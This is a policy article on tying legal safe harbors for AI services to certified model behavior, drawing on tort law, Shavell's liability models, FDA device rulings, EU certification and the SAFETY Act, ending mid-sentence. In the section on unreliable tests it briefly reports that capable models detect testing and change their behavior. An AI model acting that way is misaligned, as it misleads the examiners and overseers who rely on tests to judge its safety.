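# Making legal protection for AI services depend on tested model behavior

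## How a legal protection can depend on a test

Some laws give the maker of a product or service a legal benefit only if an examiner has first approved it. The benefit may be permission to sell, a defense in court or complete immunity from lawsuits. A safe harbor is a rule that protects a party from a legal claim or penalty if the party has met stated conditions. The idea is old and fairly ordinary. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's *Litigation and Regulation* (2009) gives the example of a person with a certificate from a CPR course, who is exempt from negligence claims when a resuscitation fails.

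Lawmakers and scholars now propose similar bargains for AI services such as chatbots. The approval could then cover model behavior, meaning what an AI system does in response to inputs. Whether that can work depends partly on how good the tests are. It also depends on ordinary injury law, because a protection is worth only what its holder would have to pay without it.

### Negligence, the standard of care and strict liability

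A person injured by a product or service can usually sue for damages under tort law, which in the United States is mostly state law. Most such claims allege negligence. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) defines negligence as a rule under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than the courts require. This required level is called the standard of care, which Nolo's *Standard of Care Definition* describes as the caution that a reasonable person would exercise in the circumstances. For a chatbot maker, it might include testing the system before release, warning users about known errors and fixing the errors that users report. A jury decides after the injury whether the maker did enough. The injured person must also prove that the lack of care caused the harm.

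Strict liability drops the question of care. The injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts reserve this rule mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives, but in the middle of the twentieth century they extended a form of it to defective products, because injured people had trouble proving what a manufacturer had done wrong. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how the product rule has since drifted back toward negligence. A single item that leaves the factory with a flaw still brings liability without fault. Someone who complains about the design must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and someone who complains about the warnings must show that they were inadequate. A harmful chatbot answer looks more like a design problem than a factory flaw, since every customer uses the same model, so even a product claim against its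 maker would probably turn into an argument about what a reasonable developer would have built. (A court may first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product at all.)

A defendant who obeyed safety rules can normally still be found negligent, even though violating a safety statute can establish negligence by itself, a doctrine called negligence per se. In *Myrick v. Mastagni*, a California appeal from 2010, a building owner argued that it had no duty to retrofit before 2018, the deadline in a local ordinance. The court rejected the argument and noted that courts have generally disfavored compliance as a defense. Passing every required test therefore gives a developer some useful evidence of care but little more, unless a legislature grants stronger protection for passing.

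### Six benefits, from weakest to strongest

| Benefit | What the holder gains | What an injured person can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission to sell | Entry to a market that the law otherwise closes | Sue as usual |
| Regulatory waiver | Temporary freedom from a rule, such as a licensing rule, usually under supervision | Sue as usual |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court takes it as true that the holder used reasonable care | Sue, and win by proving the opposite |
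| Affirmative defense | The claim fails or shrinks if the holder proves certain facts | Sue, and dispute those facts |
| Cap on damages | A ceiling on what the holder pays | Sue and win, but collect only up to the ceiling |
| Full immunity | Freedom from the claim | Sue only under an exception, if there is one |

The order in the table is rough. Permission to sell gives no protection against claims by injured customers, but a company may value it above everything else in the table because it has no revenue without it. A cap of $50 million is worth nothing to a company that never faces a claim that large, and a complete defense that is easy to prove can be worth more than any cap. Benefits can also combine. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, can remove the right to sue under state law, so a federal permission to sell that carries preemption comes close to immunity.

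### One claim under three rules

In an invented case, a woman who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether she can add a common painkiller, and it answers yes. She suffers internal bleeding and loses $300,000 in hospital bills and wages. She sues the chatbot's maker for negligence. The maker holds a certificate from an approved examiner.

If the certificate has no special legal effect, her lawyers demand the company's internal records. If those records show that employees knew the chatbot made errors about drug combinations and released it anyway, the jury weighs that against the certificate and may well find for her.

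A rebuttable presumption changes less than its name suggests, because the plaintiff already had to prove that the maker was careless. The same internal records could still win her the case. The presumption matters most when her evidence is weak, because a jury that might have inferred carelessness from the bad answer alone now has to start by assuming the maker was careful. A legislature can make the presumption harder to overcome by requiring unusually strong proof.

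To use an affirmative defense, the maker must show that it held the certificate on the day of the injury. It may also have to show that the certificate covered the version the plaintiff used and that the maker had kept to the conditions. If it succeeds and the defense is a complete one, the records about known errors no longer help her, however bad they look. Her lawyers would do better to ask what the maker had changed since the examination.

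Under full immunity, the maker asks the judge to dismiss the case at the start. The woman's lawyers may never see the records, and she and her insurer bear the $300,000. An exception for serious misconduct could let her case proceed, but she may need the records to show that the exception applies. Immunity can also be narrower. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes to shield certified developers from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless the developers were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The woman in this example did not misuse the model, so that shield would not block her claim.

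### Process, documents and behavior

An examiner can certify three things about an AI service. The first is the developer's process, which covers how the company assesses risks, who approves a release, and how staff handle incidents. The second is a set of published documents, such as a safety plan or a description of a model's known limits. The third is the model's measured behavior, such as the share of medical questions it answers correctly. In the invented case, a process certificate would mean that the company had a procedure for reviewing medical answers, and a document certificate would mean that it had published a policy about them. Only a behavior certificate could mean that someone had asked the chatbot about drug combinations and checked its answers.

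Most schemes certify process or documents. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) compared ten instruments, including the EU AI Act's regime for high-risk systems and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. They found the instruments strong on process and risk management, but none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Their paper argues for certifying outcomes, so they had an interest in finding that gap. Still, the division they describe is easy to see in the instruments themselves, since ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard for how an organization manages AI.

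Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that rules about management work best when companies differ widely and regulators have trouble monitoring what those companies produce. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this argument to AI, which they consider too varied for fixed rules. The same chatbot may draft contracts and discuss chest pain, and no single test covers both uses.

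Regulators also lack agreed pass marks for most tasks. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), people can objectively measure human and machine performance on some tasks, such as analyzing medical scans, and set a minimum standard, but most human activities have no generally agreed measures. A regulator can still require a developer to have a review procedure without first deciding what counts as good advice about a divorce. Such process rules also tend to impose lighter burdens. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that scientific uncertainty can justify delaying limits on what developers may do with AI, but is a reason to adopt rules about how they do it.

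Models also change quickly. Ball writes that developers update model weights almost weekly, and concludes that the company is a more stable target for regulation than the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, partly for other reasons. Thieves can steal a model, and a system used only inside the company can cause harm, so an auditor who examines only the public product will miss some of the danger.

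Test results can be unreliable. A sample of answers carries sampling error, and small changes in how a tester phrases a question can change a model's score. If scores are that sensitive, approval based on benchmarks will "falsely certify unsafe systems," a phrase *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) quotes from earlier research. The paper proposes a statistical certificate that bounds how a system responds to limited changes to its inputs. This is a more exact test of behavior, but a narrow one. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that capable models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behavior.

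These are strong reasons to examine the company, but they do not establish that a well-run company has a well-behaved model, which is the link that matters for a legal protection. The woman in the invented case complains about an answer, and a protection based on process would take away her claim because the company had good procedures.

### Why use lawsuits and tests together

Lawsuits and advance tests are both meant to make companies take care, so it is fair to ask why a society needs both. The classic economic answer, Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), identifies four considerations: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether an injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

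Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, then set out the argument mathematically. A company spends *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as spending rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care minimizes the sum of spending and expected harm:

*x* + *p(x)h*

A company that faces only lawsuits minimizes a smaller sum,

*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

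where *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is the value of the company's assets, which limits what it can pay. It spends too little whenever some victims do not sue or the harm exceeds its assets. A regulator can order spending directly but cannot observe each company's *h*. It has to set one standard for everybody, which demands too much of the safer companies and too little of the riskier ones.

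This example uses invented figures to show how the two tools fit together. Suppose half of all chatbot makers would each do $8 million of harm in an accident, and the other half would each do $392 million. The chance of an accident is 0.5/(1 + *x*), where *x* is in millions of dollars. Victims sue 64% of the time, and every maker can pay in full.

| Rule | Low-risk maker spends | High-risk maker spends |
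| --- | --- | --- |
| The ideal | $1 million | $13 million |
| Lawsuits only | $0.6 million | $10.2 million |
| One standard only | $9 million | $9 million |
| A standard plus lawsuits | $1 million | $10.2 million |
| The same standard, with immunity for makers that meet it | $1 million | $1 million |

When makers can also be sued, the regulator can set the standard at only $1 million, because the threat of damages leads the high-risk maker to go far beyond it. Shavell shows that combining regulation with lawsuits is best whenever lawsuits are imperfect but still strong enough to have this effect. If lawsuits are too weak to make anyone exceed the standard, regulation alone works just as well.

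The last row extends Shavell's model and shows how a safe harbor can go wrong. Immunity removes the high-risk maker's reason to exceed the standard, so its spending drops to $1 million and its chance of an accident rises from about 4.5% to 25%. The legislature could make up for this by raising the standard to $9 million, but it would then be back to relying on regulation alone.

Care also consists of many precautions rather than a single sum of money, and an examiner sees only some of them. Shavell's 2005 survey notes that if a court cannot observe a precaution, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, the negligence rule gives no incentive to take it. A certificate that confers immunity has the same weakness wherever the test has a gap. If the examiner checks medical answers only in English, the maker loses its legal reason to work on the Spanish ones, though it may still do so to protect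 its reputation. Immunity also removes court review, which *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) argues should be more detailed than a regulator's because it takes place only after harm has occurred.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer have the best reply to this worry. In their model, a useful product is worth more to society than its maker can earn from it, the government cannot make up the difference with subsidies, and courts sometimes hold a safe company liable by mistake. Fear of those mistakes keeps some good products off the market. A regulator that sorts safe companies from unsafe ones in advance can remove that fear, even if the regulator also makes mistakes. The companies it approves should get complete immunity if the product is worth having even from an unsafe company that takes no precautions. Otherwise, approved companies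 should still face lawsuits, but with lower damages. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that immunity might suit vaccines but not airplanes.

The argument for full immunity relies heavily on the model's assumption that safe companies' accident rate does not vary with the precautions they take, so immunity cannot raise it by making them less careful. That assumption may be reasonable for a fixed design that an engineer has correctly judged to be safe, but it fits a chatbot badly if the maker changes it every week and could make it less safe. For AI services, the argument for reduced damages therefore seems stronger than the argument for full immunity.

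### Who opts in

Ball's scheme is voluntary, so a developer would join only if the shield were worth more than it cost to earn. In an example with invented figures, certification halves a developer's damages, and the audit and the fixes needed to pass it cost $6 million a year. A developer that expects to pay $20 million a year in damages would save $10 million, so it would join and come out $4 million ahead. A developer that expects to pay $4 million would save only $2 million and would stay out. The break-even point is $12 million in expected damages. A shield that removed all damages would lower it to $6 million and attract more developers, but certified developers would then have no lawsuits to fear.

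A company's expected damages are a poor guide to how dangerous its chatbot is. A large company may expect $20 million in claims simply because it has many customers. A start-up with a riskier chatbot may expect very little, because it has few assets to lose or because its victims cannot trace their injuries to a chatbot's advice. In Shavell's analysis, lawsuits work badly and regulation is most useful in those two situations. A voluntary shield also has the least to offer there.

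### Four questions to ask of any scheme

1. What is granted? The answer includes the type of benefit and the claims it covers. Immunity from claims over customers' misuse leaves a developer open to claims over its model's own mistakes.

2. What is certified? It may be the company's process, its documents or its model's behavior. If it is behavior, the version and the conditions of the test matter as well.

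3. Who certifies? It may be a government agency, a private verifier or, in the weakest arrangement, the developer itself. Money matters here. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, whereas Ball wants several private bodies to compete for developers under a government commission that can revoke their licenses.

4. How is it lost? Some approvals end without anyone having to prove wrongdoing. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives the example of an aircraft's standard airworthiness certificate, which stays in effect only while the required maintenance continues. Brundage and colleagues would have audit findings lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold, since a change to a model can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. Ball's private bodies could withdraw protection from a developer that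 broke their standards, but they would audit each developer only once a year.

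## Medical devices: approval, lawsuits and later changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. A device can be a bandage, a pacemaker or a piece of software, because the legal definition, as LexBlog explains, depends on a product's intended use and not on its technology. A small share of the devices the FDA allows are also protected from most state lawsuits over their safety, depending on how closely the FDA reviewed them.

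### Two routes to market

Congress created the present system in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, after several devices had failed badly. One was the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that about 2.2 million American women used in the early 1970s and that was linked to serious infections and deaths. The law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and replacement heart valves in Class III.

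A new Class III device is supposed to go through premarket approval. This process matters in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008), the later of two lawsuits against the device maker Medtronic that settled what effect an approval has in court. The manufacturer files an application, often several volumes long, with every study of the device it knows of, a full description of the components and manufacturing process, and the proposed label. The FDA can consult outside experts or demand more data. It approves the device only if, after weighing the likely benefits against the likely harm, it finds a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. A dangerous device can pass this test. The FDA once allowed a heart pump for children with failing hearts even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived.

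The other route is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the law. The FDA decides whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Congress had let existing devices stay on sale in 1976, and it did not want to give their makers a monopoly by requiring only newcomers to go through the full process. A 510(k) application can include test results, but the FDA is mainly judging whether the new device is similar enough to the predicate.

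In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court cited figures from a 1987 hearing, according to which FDA staff spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket approval application and 20 hours on each 510(k) review. The shorter 510(k) route became the normal one. In 2005, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through it and granted premarket approval to 32. The FDA has also authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, about 96% of them through 510(k).

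### Lohr: clearance without protection

Lora Lohr, who depended on a pacemaker, received a Medtronic model in 1987. The FDA had cleared its lead (the wire that carries the signal to the heart) through 510(k) in 1982. The pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. She and her husband sued in Florida for negligence and strict liability.

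Medtronic relied on a clause in the 1976 law that forbids states to impose any safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A jury that awards damages for a bad design is in effect telling the manufacturer to use another design, so Medtronic argued that the clause blocked the whole lawsuit.

The Supreme Court let the Lohrs' lawsuit go ahead. The FDA had never required the lead to have any particular design. It had found only that the lead was equivalent to older ones, and the Court agreed with a lower court that the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety." If the older device was dangerous, the newer one could be as dangerous and still pass. The FDA's letter had warned Medtronic that clearance was not approval and that presenting it as approval would be misleading.

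The federal manufacturing and labeling rules that applied to the lead also applied to nearly every other device, and the Court held that such general rules did not displace Florida law. It added that a state may award damages when its rule matches a federal one, since the manufacturer then has no extra requirement to meet. Lawyers call a claim based on such a matching rule a parallel claim.

### Riegel: approval with protection

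Charles Riegel had a heart attack in 1996. His doctor tried to widen a blocked artery with a Medtronic balloon catheter, a Class III device that had received premarket approval two years earlier. The label warned against using it in arteries as calcified as Riegel's and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst. Riegel was put on life support and had emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife Donna sued under New York law over the catheter's design, label and manufacture.

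The Court ruled for Medtronic by eight votes to one. It found that the federal government had imposed requirements on this particular catheter, because the FDA had judged the design acceptable and obliged Medtronic to make it with almost no deviation. It also found that New York's injury law would add a different requirement, since a jury might demand a catheter that was safer but less effective than the approved one, and that would disrupt the federal scheme as much as a state regulation would. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the ruling covers claims of strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in matters from design and testing to labeling and sale, where they go beyond the federal requirements. A patient can still bring a parallel claim if the maker departed from the approved design and state law provides a remedy for that.

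These two rulings largely protect a manufacturer that has satisfied the FDA that its device is safe and effective, but not one that has shown only equivalence. This distinction comes from the wording of one statute, not from a general principle of American law. The FDA also reviews new drugs closely, but the drug law has no clause that gives manufacturers this protection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court upheld the claim of a woman who had lost her forearm to gangrene after an injection of an approved drug.

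### What injured patients lose

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter in *Riegel*, objected that the 1976 law gives patients no federal compensation to replace the lawsuits they lose. The FDA can order a recall or a refund, but neither covers a patient's medical bills. Victims of the Dalkon Shield had filed more than 500 lawsuits by early 1976, and Ginsburg found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to abolish such suits without saying so. She also quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who wrote in 1997 that even the most thorough regulation may fail to identify a device's problems.

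The evidence behind an approval can also be limited, and most of it comes from the manufacturer. In 2009 the medical researchers Sanket Dhruva, Lisa Bero and Rita Redberg reviewed the studies behind 78 premarket approvals of heart and blood vessel devices. About 65% of the approvals relied on a single study, and only 27% of the studies were randomized.

Injured patients do not reliably regain the right to sue when a company misleads the FDA, either. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), people who blamed bone screws for their injuries claimed that a consultant had lied to the FDA to get the screws cleared. The Supreme Court held that federal law bars such claims under state law. It is therefore mainly up to the FDA to hold a company accountable for misleading it.

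Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, replied that juries see the injured patient in court but not the patients whom the device helped. The Supreme Court also suggested that Congress had worried less about injured patients than about people who would go without new devices if juries in fifty states could second-guess each one. Justice John Paul Stevens voted for Medtronic because he thought the statute's text required it, but he saw no evidence that Congress had reasoned this way.

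Scalia's point is strongest for risks that the FDA could see when it made its decision. An agency that has compared a catheter's chance of bursting with its benefits is probably a better judge of the design than a jury. The argument is much weaker for flaws that come to light later, because nobody weighed them. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, and the FDA must withdraw approval from a device it finds unsafe under the conditions on its label, but this helps only future patients. (Riegel's own case is a poor test of either view, since his doctor had gone against the label twice.)

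Protection also comes with a restriction: the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA judges the change by largely the same criteria as the original application. A catheter maker can work under this rule, but a software company that wants to retrain its model every few months would find it much harder.

### Approving changes in advance

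Congress gave software makers a way around this problem in December 2022. A manufacturer can now file a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without filing a new application for each one. This option is available under premarket approval, 510(k) and De Novo classification, the route for new low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

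The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts that a plan should contain. The recommendations are not binding, and the current edition dates from August 2025.

The first part describes the planned changes. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The device must keep its intended use.

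The second part is the protocol for making and testing each change. It covers where new data will come from, how the company will retrain the model, and what score the new version must reach. The company must keep the test data away from the people and processes that train the model, or the score will look better than it should. The protocol also explains how the company will tell users about an update and watch for problems afterward. If a new version misses its target because of something in the plan, the company records the failure and does not release that version.

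In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the original device with versions that each include one change, and sets out the benefits and risks, including the risk of bias against some patients. It also considers how the changes might affect one another and what happens when all are in place.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms, so its plan allows it to retrain the model on more data. The new version must significantly reduce false alarms, and its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, may not fall more than a set margin below the original's.

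The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so these are invented. The original model catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a margin of three points, so the floor is 87%. The retrained model produces a third fewer false alarms and catches 895 of 1,000 emergencies in the test data, or 89.5%. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 87.6%, which is above the floor, so the company can update the label, tell its users, file the paperwork internally and release the new version. If the company had tested only 200 emergencies and the model had caught 179, the score would still have been 89.5%, but the company could not have released the update because the lower end of the interval would have been about 85.3%.

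In the FDA's variation on this example, the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, which the old one could not do, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The manufacturer must file a new submission because its plan contained no method for testing predictions. The agency's other examples set similar limits on what manufacturers can change without a new submission.

| Device | Proposed change | New submission? |
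| --- | --- | --- |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Run on two more smartphones that meet the plan's camera specification | No |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use images from a heat-sensing camera | Yes, the plan does not include it |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Sell a version directly to patients | Yes, it brings new risks |
| Ventilator software | Retrain as planned, but check the results against a different reference standard | Yes, the company did not follow the protocol |
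| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Also detect collapsed lungs | Yes, the plan does not include it |

Changing the plan itself will also generally require a new submission. A company that departs from its plan is generally selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which the FDA can seize. A competitor that claims equivalence to a device with a plan must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with later versions made under the plan. Without that rule, small unreviewed changes could accumulate from one product to the next.

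These plans also raise a question the Court did not face in *Riegel*. The Court protected Medtronic because the FDA had examined the catheter in the form Medtronic sold. Under a change control plan, a patient may be treated by a version of the software that no one at the FDA has seen, though the company tested it by a method the FDA accepted. A manufacturer with premarket approval would presumably argue that the protection extends to every version made under the plan. That argument seems reasonable for the intensive care monitor, which performs one task and has two error rates. A comparable plan for a general-purpose chatbot would be hard to write, because retraining can change its answers on thousands of subjects, including in ways nobody planned.

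### Certifying the company instead

The FDA had earlier tried to avoid the problem of changing software by examining the company that makes it. In 2017 it launched the Software Precertification pilot, which was meant to let companies with a strong record of building and monitoring safe software put new products through a shorter review. The FDA limited the pilot to nine participants, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, because federal law requires special clearance before an agency collects the same information from ten or more parties.

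FDA staff visited the companies, or met them remotely, to assess how they developed software, handled complaints and fixed defects. They identified 250 possible indicators and measures, grouped under headings such as defects, security and rollbacks (returning to an earlier version after a bad update). They also prepared mock applications to see whether a company appraisal combined with a shortened product review would support a sound decision, while the real applications went through the ordinary process.

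In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA concluded that it could not practically run such a program under existing law. It had no power to demand information beyond what the statute already required. It had also limited the formal trial to De Novo applications, and few suitable devices came forward. Because each De Novo decision creates a new category of device, with rules for everyone who later enters it, any special rules written for a pilot company would also have bound competitors outside the pilot. The trade publication RAPS, in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, quoted an expert who felt vindicated because they had warned the agency early on that it lacked the authority.

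Congress could fix the legal problem, but the pilot's other findings would be harder to address through legislation. The FDA found that company appraisals could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that those reviews were especially valuable for novel and higher-risk ones. It also said that it needed more work before it could identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. These findings partly reflect a weakness in the experiment, since the first appraisals had no fixed criteria and their results were too vague to guide decisions. Still, after years of voluntary cooperation from nine companies, the agency was not willing to trust a good company's product without reviewing it. That is some evidence against basing a legal protection for AI on process alone.

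### Decision support and generative AI in 2026

In 2016 Congress exempted some medical decision-support software from FDA review by removing it from the definition of a device. The exemption covers software that gives recommendations to health professionals, does not analyze medical images or signals, and lets the professional check the basis for its advice. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.

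In January 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced revised guidance on decision support and on low-risk wellness products, as RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026) recounts. The FDA had previously regarded offering a doctor a single recommendation as a reason to regulate software as a device. Under the revised guidance, it says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

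The companies that benefit can get to market faster, but they get no protection from state lawsuits. If the FDA has imposed no requirements on a product, state law has nothing to conflict with, and an injured patient can sue as usual. A developer that wanted protection like that in *Riegel* would have to ask for more regulation.

The FDA's approach to generative AI, which produces text or images, is less settled. The agency has no separate approval route for generative products, and whether a chatbot counts as a device still depends on its intended use. Innolitics, a consultancy that works on FDA submissions, thinks the agency is still catching up and the first few applications will probably be slow and hard. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem* identifies a deeper problem, which is that the device rules work best for a narrow tool with a single manufacturer, such as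 software that flags suspicious spots on a lung scan. A generative product may run on one company's model, be trained further by a second company and include add-ons from others. The company that holds the FDA's permission might not control the change that makes the product unsafe. Trang (2025), in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, reports that the device system misses much of the generative AI used in clinics, and discusses licensing as an alternative.

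### Europe's private examiners

In the EU, the maker of a medium- or high-risk medical device chooses and pays a notified body rather than applying to a central agency like the FDA. A notified body is usually a private company, which a national authority has designated to check products against EU law. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

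The best-known failure of this system involved breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which had examined the implants' design file and PIP's quality system. But PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland's inspectors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before they arrived. French regulators discovered the fraud in March 2010 and took the implants off the market. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. The company went bankrupt, and a French court later sent its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison.

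PIP could not pay, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She asked for €40,000 and argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The German court hearing her case asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body.

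In 2017, the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also said that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left the conditions for paying damages to national law. Schmitt lost in Germany that year because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had cause for suspicion. French courts issued conflicting rulings for years, and in 2021 an appeals court in Paris held that the company had been negligent.

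TÜV Rheinland said it was also a victim of the fraud, and the facts give this some support. But an inspection gives patients very little protection if a dishonest manufacturer can pass it by cleaning up before the inspector arrives. The EU has since rewritten its device law, and notified bodies must now make at least one unannounced visit every five years and test samples of the product. The equivalent for AI would be to test the model that customers actually use, without telling the developer when.

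The option of suing the certifier also deserves more attention in American proposals. A private certifier that may have to pay damages for a careless certificate has a reason to examine a company thoroughly, even when that company is its customer. If a legislature gave immunity to both the developer and the certifier, an injured person would have nobody to sue.

### The EU AI Act

The EU copied much of this system into its AI Act of 2024. Providers of "high-risk" AI must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight, and then affix the CE mark. If the AI is part of a product that already needs a notified body, as most medical software does, that body checks the AI requirements in the same examination.

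The Act also lists sensitive uses of AI outside such products, including hiring and credit scoring. Providers assess most of these systems themselves. The main exception is some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Self-assessment is a weaker check than the one PIP got around, although national authorities can investigate later. Providers of the general-purpose models behind chatbots have separate duties that don't involve a notified body.

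A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification." If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This is close to the American idea of a change control plan. Certificates from notified bodies last at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed uses, and the notified body can withdraw them earlier.

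The CE mark lets the provider sell a product but does not protect the provider from lawsuits. A revised EU product liability law that expressly covers software applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force. In 2026 the EU postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

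## The SAFETY Act: liability limits for approved security products

Under the SAFETY Act of 2002, companies can apply to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for liability protection for products and services that prevent terrorist attacks or limit the harm they cause. If DHS approves a product or service, the law limits what victims of an attack can recover from the seller. Companies can sell without approval, but they then face ordinary injury law. A medical device maker, by contrast, applies to the FDA for permission to sell, and any protection from lawsuits is a side effect.

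### Why Congress passed it

The maker of a bomb detector earns a modest profit on each machine, but one missed bomb could bring claims for hundreds of deaths. Companies normally insure against such claims, but after September 11, 2001, insurers were still working out what terrorism might cost them, and technology companies struggled to get coverage for the largest losses. Congress wanted to prevent fear of lawsuits from keeping life-saving technology off the market, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006).

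Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model describes the same problem, and one of the Act's criteria is whether a product would probably go unused without the protection. But DHS can approve a product that fails this criterion, and it seems to apply the criterion loosely. Madison Square Garden and Yankee Stadium both hold approvals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Liability and an obscure law*. Presumably they would have had security anyway.

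The Act covers services, software and even advice. The Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies* lists dog teams that detect explosives, the security program at the Colorado Rockies' baseball stadium, the protective design of a San Francisco skyscraper and a set of standards for the security industry.

### Designation and the insurance cap

Designation is the lower of the Act's two levels of approval. The statute, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023), lists seven criteria for it, including the product's usefulness and effectiveness, the size of the seller's potential liability, and the risk to the public if nobody deploys the product. An applicant need not meet all seven, and DHS decides how much weight to give each one. The agency can run its own studies or rely on the seller's.

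The *Regulations to Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2006) also let DHS consider evidence that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one it has already designated. Such evidence can help a seller earn a cap on damages, whereas in *Lohr*, equivalence to an older device did not protect Medtronic from lawsuits.

A designated seller must carry liability insurance, and its total liability for an attack cannot exceed the coverage that DHS requires. DHS may not require more coverage than private insurers reasonably offer, or so much that the cost would unreasonably distort the product's price.

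Suppose DHS requires the maker of a bomb detector to carry $50 million of insurance. A bomb gets past the machine, and the victims prove $400 million of losses that the maker would otherwise owe. They share $50 million, or 12.5 cents for each dollar they lost. They cannot collect punitive damages, and a victim with no physical injury gets nothing for emotional distress. The court also subtracts what victims receive from their own insurance or from government benefits. The case must go to federal court, although the judge generally applies the law of the state where the attack took place.

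In Shavell's formula, designation replaces the company's assets, *y*, with the required insurance. That greatly weakens the incentive to take care for a company with $5 billion in assets. But it helps the victims of a start-up with $2 million, because they can collect up to $50 million from an insurer. The insurance requirement is probably the Act's most useful feature for AI services, because some chatbot makers could never pay for the harm they might cause.

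But the cap still applies if the seller lets its required insurance lapse. DHS can end the designation of a seller that fails to confirm its coverage, but since 2006 sellers have had to provide the yearly confirmation only if DHS asks for it. Victims could be left with a capped claim against an uninsured seller that has little money.

### Certification and the government contractor defense

The higher level, certification, relies on a defense that courts created for government suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that contractors could escape liability for designs the government had approved. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OSAI Issues Guidance on the Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-Terror Technologies* (2015), a contractor had to prove that the government had issued or approved reasonably precise specifications, that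 the product conformed to them, and that the contractor had disclosed any dangers known to it but not to the government.

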